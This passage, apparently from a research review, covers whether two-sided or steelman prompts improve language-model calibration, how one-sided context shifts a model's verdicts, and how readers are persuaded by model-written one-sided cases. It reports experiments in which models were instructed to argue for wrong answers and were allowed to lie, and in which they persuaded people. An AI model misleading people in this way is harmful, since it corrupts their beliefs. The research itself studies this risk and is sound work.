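| Prompt | What the model had to do | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pros and cons | List reasons why the event is likely or unlikely | −0.009 | 15.2 |
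| Premortem | Imagine that it happened, then that it didn't, and explain each | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Consider how a different past would change the forecast | −0.004 | 16.2 |
| Self-critique | Look for errors in its own reasoning and revise | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | Write a three-turn debate and analyse it | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Update a starting probability for each piece of information | +0.030 | 19.9 |
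| Propose-evaluate-select | Write five candidate answers, weigh them and choose one | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Both losses were statistically significant, but none of the five improvements was. The models' Brier scores averaged about 0.22 across all the prompts, so worsening by 0.03 would bring them close to 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%.

The study is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. For the pros-and-cons prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of about 0.020 to a loss of about 0.002. Schoenegger and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis that ignored the grouping of forecasts by question and model. The pros-and-cons and premortem prompts seemed to help there, but neither result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts tested.

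Arguments could add little on some of the questions, such as whether the average temperature at a French airport would be higher on 15 December than on 8 December. A model without a weather forecast can list reasons on both sides, but it has little useful evidence for either.

The last column shows that all five argument prompts moved forecasts slightly further from 50%, contrary to the common expectation that arguing both sides makes a model less sure. An explicit warning about overconfidence had almost no effect, leaving forecasts 13.7 points from 50% and the Brier score unchanged. More extreme forecasts aren't necessarily worse, however. Step-by-step reasoning moved them to 17.2 points from 50%, and the Brier score improved by 0.011, though that improvement wasn't significant either.

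### Why two of the prompts did harm

The propose-evaluate-select prompt looks like DINCO with arguments added, since the model generates rivals and compares them. The important difference may be that it then keeps one and discards the rest. Let $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ be candidate forecasts with average $\bar{p}$, and let $y$ be the outcome. Then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - y)^2 = (\bar{p} - y)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(p_i - \bar{p})^2$$

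The left side is the expected Brier score for picking a candidate at random, and the first term on the right is the score for using the candidates' average. The second term is their variance, which is never negative. For candidates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, it is 0.045. Choosing one candidate therefore scores worse than averaging them, unless the model can pick out the better ones. Schoenegger and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models become confused when they must propose and evaluate competing predictions at the same time.

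The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts of all 38 prompts, possibly because the model counted overlapping information more than once. Suppose the model starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, and finds three arguments that each seem to double the odds. Treating them as independent gives odds of 24 to 7, or 77%. If all three rest on the same news, the odds should double only once, to 6 to 7, or 46%. A long list of counter-arguments from a devil's-advocate prompt can cause the same error, much as duplicate rivals distort DINCO's total.

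In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 consider the factors for and against each event before forecasting it. Its Brier score was 0.155, worse than the 0.122 it got with a plain prompt. Both prompts scored 0.341 on events that happened, but considering both sides raised the score from 0.050 to 0.091 on events that didn't.

PaLM 2's plain forecasts were low, which suited a set in which only about a quarter of the events happened. When Pratt and colleagues had the model write a rationale first, its probabilities rose. The rationales seem to have made events in general look more likely, without helping the model identify which would occur. Weighting the two outcomes equally, which removes most of the advantage of low forecasts, narrowed the gap between the scores with and without rationales but didn't close it (0.216 against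 0.196).

PaLM 2's probabilities were also inconsistent, but they added up to less than 100%, whereas those from the models that rated rival answers added up to more. On average, it gave events a probability of 25% and their opposites 60%, for a total of about 86%. DINCO's division would leave such forecasts unchanged because it applies only to totals above 100%.

### Reasoning models and newer tests

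In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts on the same questions and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The most thorough two-sided prompt asked the model to list reasons the answer might be no and reasons it might be yes, and to rate the strength of each. The model then combined them into a first estimate, checked that estimate for over- and underconfidence, and gave a final forecast. The Brier score got worse by 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

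Combining the premortem with another prompt about imagined scenarios also worsened the score by 0.004. Each prompt alone had improved it by 0.007 or 0.008, so those small gains may have been noise. The only significant effect was again for the worse, a loss of 0.023 from a prompt that asked for odds conditional on related events. Schoenegger and colleagues report that including the reasoning models made little difference.

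All of these models are old. Two 2026 studies tested newer ones, but neither compared two-sided prompts with plain ones, so they don't show whether the result still holds. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions with a plain prompt. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. These were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than a forecast based on how often such questions resolve yes, and newer versions were not significantly better than older ones. The scores leave plenty of room for a better prompt to help.

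Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested whether more reasoning improves calibration. They asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the models gave a range that should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high widened the ranges somewhat but did not significantly increase how often they contained the true value.

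Comparing a model's responses with known answers did help, but a two-sided prompt doesn't give the model that feedback. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each model's responses to calculate how much wider its ranges needed to be, then widened the ranges on the remaining questions. This brought most of them close to the 95% target. Training can use known outcomes too. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* reports a 2026 experiment that trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120b, with rewards based on the accuracy of its probabilities on resolved questions. Most of the trained versions forecast better than the original.

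Some forecasting systems already require the model to consider both outcomes. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) uses a template, adapted from the forecasting site Metaculus, that has the model describe a scenario that leads to no and another that leads to yes before it gives a probability. Adding a devil's-advocate prompt to such a system would largely repeat this instruction.

### Comparison or argument

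The evidence suggests that comparing alternative answers on one scale helps more than writing arguments about them. DINCO's division uses no arguments, and it improved both calibration and discrimination in all six models in the table. In Tian and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 on science questions, listing four answers helped far more than reasoning about one. The forecasting prompts required many arguments but produced no reliable gain.

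The successes come from factual questions and the failures mostly from forecasts, so the two aren't cleanly comparable. A yes-or-no forecast also leaves a model fewer answers to weigh against each other, since a model that gives 30% to yes has already given 70% to no. A direct test would use the same factual questions in four versions: a plain prompt, arguments only, separate ratings only, and both. If comparing answers accounts for most of the benefit, adding arguments to the separate ratings should make little difference.

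Arguments could still turn up answers that the ratings leave out. DINCO works only with the rivals that the model generates, so if the model never lists Antarctica, dividing the ratings can't add it. A devil's-advocate prompt might. The user could then have the model rate Antarctica and the Sahara in fresh conversations, as neutral candidates and without the argument in view, so that a persuasive case for one doesn't inflate its rating.

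## How arguing one side changes the model's own confidence

A language model bases each reply on its context, all the text in the conversation so far. Suppose a user asks for the strongest case that the Sahara is the largest desert and then asks, in the same chat, how likely that is to be true. The context now includes the model's own one-sided essay, so the model may give a different probability than it would in a fresh chat, even though nobody has given it any new facts.

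### Debates that both sides expected to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, measured models' confidence while they argued for assigned sides. Ten models debated six policy motions, such as whether G20 countries should join a single carbon market. Each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other side's case, then a rebuttal and a closing speech with access to all speeches from earlier rounds. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on how likely it thought it was to win.

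There were 60 debates in each of four conditions. Different models faced each other in one condition, and in the other three each model faced an identical copy of itself and was told so.

| Condition | Mean bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
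| Identical copies, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Identical copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%, and two bets above 75% can't both be right.

Sixty debates produce 120 final bets and 60 wins, so calibrated bets would average 50%. The actual average was 23 points too high after the opening speeches and 33 points too high at the end. The debaters bet before seeing each other's latest speech, so two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both be optimistic because they have slightly different information, but that can't explain the high averages.

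The high bets can also be checked without knowing who won, which matters because the study has no reliable record of the winners. Its six AI judges agreed unanimously on only 38.3% of the debates, and they favoured the side opposing the motion 71.7% of the time. When different models debated, both sides ended with bets above 75% in 37 debates and only one side did in 19, for a total of 93 such bets. Only one side could win each of the 37, so even if the more confident side won all of the other 19, at most 56 of the 93 bets (60%) were on the winner.

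The cost in Brier score doesn't depend on the winner either. If both sides state the same probability $p$, their average score is

$$\frac{(1-p)^2 + p^2}{2} = 0.25 + (p-0.5)^2$$

At 72.9% this is 0.30, and at 83.3% it is 0.36. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

### Winning a debate and being right

The debaters were clearly overconfident about winning, but a lawyer can expect to win a case without believing that the client is innocent. Prasad and Nguyen didn't ask the models what they thought of the motions, and most of the motions are policy proposals with no correct answer. The results therefore don't show that writing a case for the Sahara would make a model more confident that the Sahara is the largest desert.

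The results also don't show how much of the initial overconfidence came from arguing, because the debaters placed their first bets after their opening speeches. Much of it may have come from neglecting the base rate, which is how often a debater wins on average. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average opening bet was 50.0%, although the averages for individual models ranged from 36% to 57%. Base-rate neglect is a less likely explanation for the later rise to 57.1%, but two of the ten models, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, ended where they had started.

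The speech format may explain some of the rise. Debaters had to include sections headed "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win" in the rebuttal, and explain in the closing speech why any losses didn't undermine their case. A model that has just written that it is winning will probably bet more on winning. A steelman prompt requires a strong case but not usually a declaration of victory, so it may have a smaller effect.

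The betting rules are another possible problem. As Prasad and Nguyen describe them, a winner receives its own bet plus the opponent's, and a loser loses its bet. For a debater with a chance $p$ of winning, the part of the expected gain that depends on its bet $b$ is

$$pb - (1-p)b = (2p-1)b$$

This is largest at $b = 100$ whenever $p$ is above 50%, so a debater that thought its chance of winning was 55% would do best to bet everything. Unlike the Brier score, these rules don't reward honest probabilities. Most debaters still seem to have treated the bet as a probability. In debates between different models, the bet disagreed with the debater's private notes in only 9.4% of the cases where those notes contained a numerical estimate.

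Prasad and Nguyen also tried a two-sided prompt, asking debaters to consider why they would win and why their opponent could. The average bet against identical copies rose by only 3.1 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11.1 points under the ordinary prompt. The debaters still ended 20 points overconfident.

The ten models differed a lot. When different models debated, Gemma 3 27B's average bet rose by 20.8 points, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell by 1.4. All ten date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may do better or worse. The safest lesson for users is to avoid asking a model how strong its case is right after it has made that case. Asking whether the claim is true avoids confusing confidence in the case with confidence in the claim, but the essay could still affect the answer.

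### A verdict after the model's own essay

*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to asking for a verdict after a steelman. The researchers had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. In the same conversation, the model then rated Putin on four seven-point questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia. The researchers introduced the ratings as an unrelated task and told the model not to base its answers on the essay.

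The model's ratings still moved toward the position its essay took. When the prompt told the model which essay to write, a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.0 standard deviations relative to the control, and a hostile one lowered them by 1.4. The effects were larger, at 2.7 and 1.8, when the prompt said the model could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

Lehr and colleagues call these effects enormous by the standards of human research, but the comparison is misleading. The standard deviation in a human study reflects differences between people, whereas here it reflects how much one model's ratings vary when it repeats the same task. If a model gives nearly the same rating every time, a shift of a fraction of a point can count as a huge effect. The experiment is good evidence that writing an essay affects a later verdict, but a user can't tell from these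 figures how many points to subtract.

Lehr and colleagues interpret the effect of choice as a sign that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that any text in the context affects what a model writes next. They repeated the first experiment three times, sometimes letting the model write the essay and sometimes putting an essay in the user's message. The ratings shifted toward the essay in both cases. They didn't vary whether the model was offered a choice, so their results don't explain why the offer made the effect larger.

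The reply matters more for calibration than for the dispute about selfhood. If an essay affects the model's verdict regardless of who wrote it, pasting a steelman into a fresh chat won't remove that effect. Authorship may still add to it, since Nikeghbal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 abandoned more correct answers when they told it that it had written the opposing argument. But a user who wants an independent verdict has to leave the essay out, and can't rely on telling the model to ignore it.

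### One-sided arguments from other people

Experiments that give the model arguments cover many more topics than the essays on Putin. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) used 107 contested issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, which collects human-written arguments. Five models answered questions about all 107 issues, and four others answered only the ten on which those five disagreed most. Each prompt described an issue neutrally and required the model to choose one of two positions. Some prompts contained no arguments, while others contained arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

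Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. A single argument for the other side could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health-insurance law, 100% of the time when all the arguments were against it, but only 6.7% of the time when one of the four supported it.

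These examples are unusual. Triedman and Shmatikov's open-mindedness score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only changes that reverse a model's most common answer. The five models averaged between 5 and 7 on the full set. The scores were low partly because arguments for a model's existing position can't reverse it, but also because models held very firm positions on many issues. A few arguments had the opposite of the intended effect. For example, arguments against a TikTok ban increased Llama 3.1 8B's likelihood of supporting one by 12.2 points.

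Arguments can also lead a model to give an opinion it would otherwise withhold. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time. When the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones, it stopped refusing. A user who asks for a steelman first may therefore get such an opinion and mistake it for a settled view.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) compared two ways of presenting arguments to a model. The plain version of the prompt listed the arguments as text, while the dialogue version told the model that it had already agreed with each one. The study covered 30 historical, political and religious questions, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side. The table shows the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was "I agree"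 when it had to respond directly to a statement.

| Model | No arguments | Plain list | Dialogue with supposed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% | 40% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 47% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 57% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Both the plain list and the dialogue increased agreement in every model, but neither consistently did so more than the other. With yes-or-no questions, the dialogue was even less effective at raising agreement, and gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 60% of questions after the plain list but only 17% after the dialogue. A model's answers can therefore shift without a history of agreement, though such a history sometimes increases the shift. Across all settings, most answers that had been negative or neutral stayed that way.

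Cisneros-Velarde also replaced the arguments with ones from other questions, which reduced agreement in most settings. If the models had only been following a hint that the user wanted agreement, irrelevant arguments should have produced nearly as much agreement. The result suggests that the content of the arguments matters, but it doesn't show that the models gave them the right weight. A similar test could separate the effect of a hint from that of the arguments in research on considering the opposite.

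These two studies suggest that a model asked for a verdict after steelmanning an assigned side will often lean toward that side, though not on every question. They measured how often a model chose a position, not the probability it stated. Most of the questions have no agreed answer, so the studies can't show whether the shifts made calibration better or worse.

### Asking for a verdict first

A user might ask for the model's opinion before requesting a steelman, hoping the model will then stick to that opinion. *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025) tested something similar on 62 political statements. Four models rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Each model then received an argument for or against the statement, written by GPT-4, either in a new prompt or in a conversation containing the model's first answer.

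Command R's average rating without arguments was −0.38. A supporting argument raised it to 0.39 in a new prompt and 0.67 in the continued conversation. Mistral's rose from about −0.3 to 0.79 in a new prompt and 0.46 in the continued conversation. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.39 to −0.53 after an opposing argument in both settings, but a supporting argument made almost no difference. Giving a first answer thus didn't reliably prevent later arguments from changing a model's rating. Recording that answer still gives the user a rating from before the essay was written.

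Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, made the same kind of comparison over longer conversations. Pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests, with each model defending its own view. The researchers asked each model for its position before and after the debate. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its position in 54.7% of cases, DeepSeek V3.1 in 44.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B in about a quarter. On a 100-point scale of agreement, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points from its initial view.

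This result is compatible with the rising bets in Prasad and Nguyen's debates because the two studies measured different things. A model can expect to win an argument while its answer to the underlying question moves toward the other side, and GPT-5 often abandoned its own view after repeatedly arguing for it. The opponent's text may also have had more effect because it contained arguments the model hadn't considered. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models disagreed, so the rates would probably be lower for questions with clear answers.

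Geng and colleagues also tested long texts that were not written to persuade the model. The models read and summarised political works of up to 80,000 words, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of questions, GPT-5 on 13.5% and GPT-OSS-120B on 6.7%. When the models researched the works on the web instead, the changes ranged from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4. Geng and colleagues suggest that web research had less effect because the models kept only short excerpts.

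Removing up to 200 of the most relevant sentences from the long texts made no consistent difference. Geng and colleagues conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. That may be true of whole books, although a book can still contain plenty of one-sided material after losing 200 sentences. A steelman is usually much shorter, so Cisneros-Velarde's finding that relevant arguments work better probably applies more closely. In a long chat, the model's verdict may reflect everything the user has pasted in or asked for, including material from hours earlier.

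### Sudden changes without visible doubt

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's confidence may not fall before an argument changes its answer, so a user may get no warning of the change. The study tested four families of open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, comparing a neutral prompt with one that included a persuasive passage for a wrong answer.

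The researchers looked for the parts of the models responsible by testing attention heads, small components that determine which earlier words affect the next one. For each head, they ran the model on the persuasive prompt but replaced that head's output with its output from the neutral prompt. This had almost no effect for most heads, but for a few in the middle layers, replacing a single head's output often restored support for the right answer.

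Those few heads mostly copy whichever option they attend to. Heads in earlier layers respond to keywords in the persuasive passage and redirect that attention toward the wrong option. In the head examined most closely, the four options formed four separate clusters. Successful persuasion moved the model's internal state from one cluster to another without a gradual rise in uncertainty.

This could plausibly explain how a steelman produces a confident wrong answer instead of a hesitant one. However, the models read passages they hadn't written and only had to pick one of four letters. A choice between letters is abrupt, so the internal jump is weak evidence of what probability a model would state after writing an essay.

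Confidence can change differently in longer conversations. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, sent repeated persuasive messages to six models that had answered yes-or-no questions, and found that confidence could decline before the answer changed. Asking the models to state their confidence often made them change their answers sooner. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, changed its answers with little warning, and 82.5% of those changes came after the first message. A steady stated probability is therefore poor evidence that an argument has had no effect.

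After each message, they asked the original question but kept it and the answer out of the main conversation, so one check couldn't affect the next. Someone testing a steelman prompt could do the same by copying the conversation at each stage and asking for the verdict only in the copy.

### Comparing verdicts across chats

To test how much a model's verdict depends on its assigned side, a user can ask for the case for a claim in one chat and the case against it in another, then ask in each chat for the probability that the claim is true. Suppose the answers are 70% and 40%. The assigned side is arbitrary, so it is not evidence about the claim. Apart from ordinary variation between runs, the 30-point gap comes from the text that the prompts produced.

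As with a set of candidate forecasts, picking one of the two chats' answers at random gives a higher (worse) expected Brier score than using their average, and the increase equals the variance of the answers. Here each answer is 15 points from the average of 55%, so the increase is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. If the answers were 60 points apart, it would be 0.09. The average may still be poorly calibrated, since the model could be wrong in the same direction in both chats, but it no longer depends on which side the user requested.

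A fresh chat with neither essay removes the effect of the assignment more directly, but it also removes any useful facts the essays brought up, such as Antarctica's low snowfall. The user could check the relevant facts from both sides and add them to the new chat in a few neutral sentences. Even these may sway the model too much, since a single argument sometimes reversed a model's position in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiments. The user could compare the new verdict with one from a chat without the facts, then judge whether the facts justify any difference.

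None of these studies tested calibration directly, which would require comparing the probabilities a model gives in the chat where it argued a side with those it gives in a fresh chat, on questions with known answers. Such a test would use the same true and false claims in every condition and ask the model for a probability in a fresh chat, after arguing for the claim, after arguing against it, and after arguing both sides. Brier scores would show whether the essays made the probabilities more accurate overall. Comparing the changes on true and false claims would show whether the model's confidence followed the evidence or only the side it had argued.

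## How people read a one-sided case written by a model

When readers aren't told that a model had to take a side, they mostly can't tell its argument from balanced analysis, and it often changes their minds even when it is wrong. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for the strongest case that the Sahara is the largest desert knows what they asked for, but if they paste the essay into a group chat, their colleagues see only a confident argument. There is much less evidence about readers who requested the case themselves.

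### What the reader knows about the prompt

A one-sided text can reach a reader in three ways:

- The reader asked for one side and knows it.
- The reader got one side without asking, because whoever runs the chatbot told it to argue.
- Someone else passed the text on without its prompt.

Most of the experiments with people concern one-sided text that the participants didn't ask for. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), for example, a model joins a group that is choosing between applicants, picks a rival to the group's favourite and gives strong reasons for the rival in at most 75 words. The model is instructed not to reveal what type of intervention it is making, so the participants aren't told that they are reading a devil's advocate's argument.

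The nearest evidence on readers who request the case themselves is Nemeth's research on human critics. When her participants knew that the experimenters had assigned a critic's side, they produced more thoughts defending their own position. A person who types a steelman prompt might likewise dismiss the result as a performance. Some doubt would be justified, because a model can also write a strong case for a false claim, but a reader who dismissed the case would miss any useful fact in it. Someone who asks out of curiosity has no position to defend and may be persuaded. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common, because none of them had people request the argument they read.

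A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Ekşi's *Can AI Make a “Thinking Partner” for Young Adults* (2026), did use a steelman partner, but it had no human participants. A small Llama model played young adults discussing whether individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change. Their partner, also a Llama model, argued against their view (steelman), questioned their reasoning (Socratic) or gave balanced information (neutral). Of 159 planned conversations, 155 were usable. On a seven-point scale, average agreement fell by 0.42 points with the steelman partner, and rose by 1.06 with the Socratic one and 1.37 with the neutral one. Trust was similar for all three, at 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5.

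Ekşi suggests that an adversarial AI may provoke resistance, but warns against generalising the results to people. Even for the simulated participants, resistance is only one explanation for lower agreement. If they initially favoured lifestyle changes and heard the case against those changes, lower agreement would mean the argument had persuaded them.

A one-sided case may be hardest to judge when it has been forwarded, though none of these experiments tested this. The reader can't question the model and may not be able to tell from the wording that the view was assigned. In Pradhan and colleagues' study, the steelmen nearly always presented the assigned view as the model's own.

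### Readers who didn't know about the assignment

Jones and colleagues told participants that they would talk to "an advisor" who might not always be correct. They didn't mention that the advisor had been instructed to argue for a particular answer. In their first experiment, each person had five conversations and saw the right answer after each one. The advisor was right in all of the first four conversations for some people, in two for others, and in none for the rest.

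Afterwards, participants rated how likely it was that the advisor's wrong statements were honest mistakes and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. The two ratings were almost identical. For the advisor that had been wrong four times, they averaged 5.7 for mistakes and 5.9 for instructions. For the one that had been right four times, the averages were 4.3 and 4.2. Once people had seen the right answers, they could tell that an advisor was unreliable, but not that it had been instructed to argue for wrong answers.

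The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure about, and the advisor always argued against their first answer. The advisor was arguing for the correct answer about half the time. Participants' accuracy fell from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it, while their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

These confidence figures aren't probabilities of being right. Jones and colleagues treat 0% as a pure guess and 100% as certainty, so a confidence of $c$ corresponds to a probability of

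$$p = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

On that reading, participants went from about 61% to 88% sure, and their overconfidence grew from about 10 to 41 points. If everyone had stated the average probability, the Brier score would have worsened from 0.26 to 0.42. Some participants may instead have used the slider as an ordinary probability scale, in which case they began underconfident but still ended 29 points overconfident.

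Later experiments varied whether people saw the right answers and how sure they were at the start. The table shows how often they adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's first answer | Saw right answers after each conversation? | Advisor right four times before | Advisor wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
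| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the advisor was no less persuasive after being wrong four times in a row. The last two rows are the most worrying, because the advisor was always wrong in the fifth conversation and participants had started out 95% confident in the right answer. Over 40% of those who hadn't been shown the advisor's mistakes still gave up the right answer.

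Much of this effect came from the arguments, which are what a steelman prompt asks for. In the same experiment, participants who saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct, with no reasons, adopted the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 42% for those who had a conversation.

People also didn't need to build up trust in the model before it could persuade them. In an experiment that compared GPT-5 with human advisors, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, while human advisors persuaded 50%. Of GPT-5's partners, 94% correctly judged that they were talking to an AI, so recognising this didn't prevent persuasion.

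### Readers with a warning and a reward

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments earned nothing for being right, and may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers. In their main experiment, 888 people each took a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

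The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful". This is a stronger hint than most chatbot users get, but the quiz takers couldn't tell from it that their partner had an assigned side.

| Partner | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
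| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

The last column shows how much readers gain on average when a coin toss decides which side the persuader argues. They gain nothing from the human persuaders and end up slightly worse off with Claude. The warning didn't prevent that loss, although most people still got the right answer when Claude argued for the wrong one.

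A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 showed a similar pattern. Participants were 75.3% accurate alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers, not overall. This comparison used human figures from the earlier experiment.

The length and wording of Claude's messages may help explain why it was more persuasive than people with money at stake. It wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with their 14. Liu and colleagues also found that it used more words expressing total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", and that persuaders who used such words more often were more successful. This is only a correlation, and something else in Claude's style may explain it. But asking for the strongest case invites such language, and a reader may take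 it as a sign of how good the evidence is.

### How persuasion and discounting can both occur

Liu and colleagues also found that people grew more sceptical of the models during the quiz. At the first question, quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer about 13 percentage points more often than a human persuader's. The rate for Claude fell by about one point per question, while the rate for human persuaders stayed level. On that trend, people still chose Claude's answer about 4 points more often at the tenth question.

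A little arithmetic shows how this can happen to a single reader. Suppose an argument seems to multiply the odds of a claim by $R$, and the reader gives it a weight $w$ between 0 (ignore it) and 1 (take it at face value):

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times R^{w}$$

The reader in the earlier example gave a worthless argument a weight of 1, which multiplied the odds by 4 and moved the reader from 30% to 63%. A suspicious reader who discounts the argument heavily, giving it a weight of one half, multiplies the odds by 2 and ends at 46%. That is still 16 points too high, because a worthless argument should not change the estimate.

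Averages can also hide differences between people. With Claude, individual quiz takers chose the assigned answer from 10% to 100% of the time. Some readers may therefore reject a commissioned case outright while others accept all of it, and neither group is necessarily well calibrated.

People may also follow an advisor they rate as unreliable. On the last question in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 61% of participants adopted the answer of an advisor that had been wrong four times before, compared with about 40% expected if they had switched at random. Afterwards they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, though by then they had also seen whether its last answer was right.

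Discounting is most useful when it is selective, with readers resisting false arguments and accepting true ones. Participants in Liu and colleagues' quiz did this to some extent. The rate at which they followed Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. After a person had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude had argued against, they followed Claude less in general (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference.

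Jones and colleagues saw almost none of that carry-over without feedback. Participants often resisted false arguments in the early conversations, yet trusted the same advisor just as much in the last one. One likely reason for the difference is that Liu and colleagues' quiz takers knew more of the answers. They got 70% right on their own, so a disagreement with Claude was decent evidence that Claude was wrong. Jones and colleagues' participants got about 49% right on deliberately difficult questions, so they had little basis for deciding who was mistaken. The money and the warning may also have made the quiz takers more careful.

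Jones and colleagues' combined data support this explanation. Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the models were only about 1 point more successful when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points. This larger gap came mostly from people who were confident and right, since confident people who were wrong resisted the truth only slightly more than unsure people did.

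A user can't rely on feeling sure, however. Participants were at least 90% confident in only a fifth of their first answers, and 45% of those were wrong. Self-rated expertise in the subject didn't help people resist persuasion either. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, and models that opened with flattery were more persuasive, though neither finding shows causation.

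The conversations did contain a clue that few readers were in a position to use. When the models argued for a false answer, 94% of their conversations included at least one false statement, compared with 7% when they argued for a true one. If half of the assigned answers are true, a reader who confirmed that a conversation contained a false statement could be about 93% sure that the answer was wrong:

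$$\frac{0.94}{0.94 + 0.07} \approx 0.93$$

These models had permission to lie, so the clue would be weaker in a good-faith steelman. It would also fail for the essay on the Sahara, which can mislead readers without saying anything false.

### One explanation or both sides

Showing readers the other side can correct errors caused by a one-sided case, but it can also lead them to abandon right answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, using GPT-3.5, which is now very old. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true. Half the claims were false, and all came from a game in which the writers had tried to fool other players.

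One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third group saw the model's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages. A fourth saw two explanations side by side, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. The last group saw both the passages and the single explanation.

The model chose its own verdict, so the single explanation was not a steelman. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how accurate people were when the verdict was right and when it was wrong.

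| What people saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia passages | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Single explanation | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Passages and single explanation | 0.87 | 0.43 |

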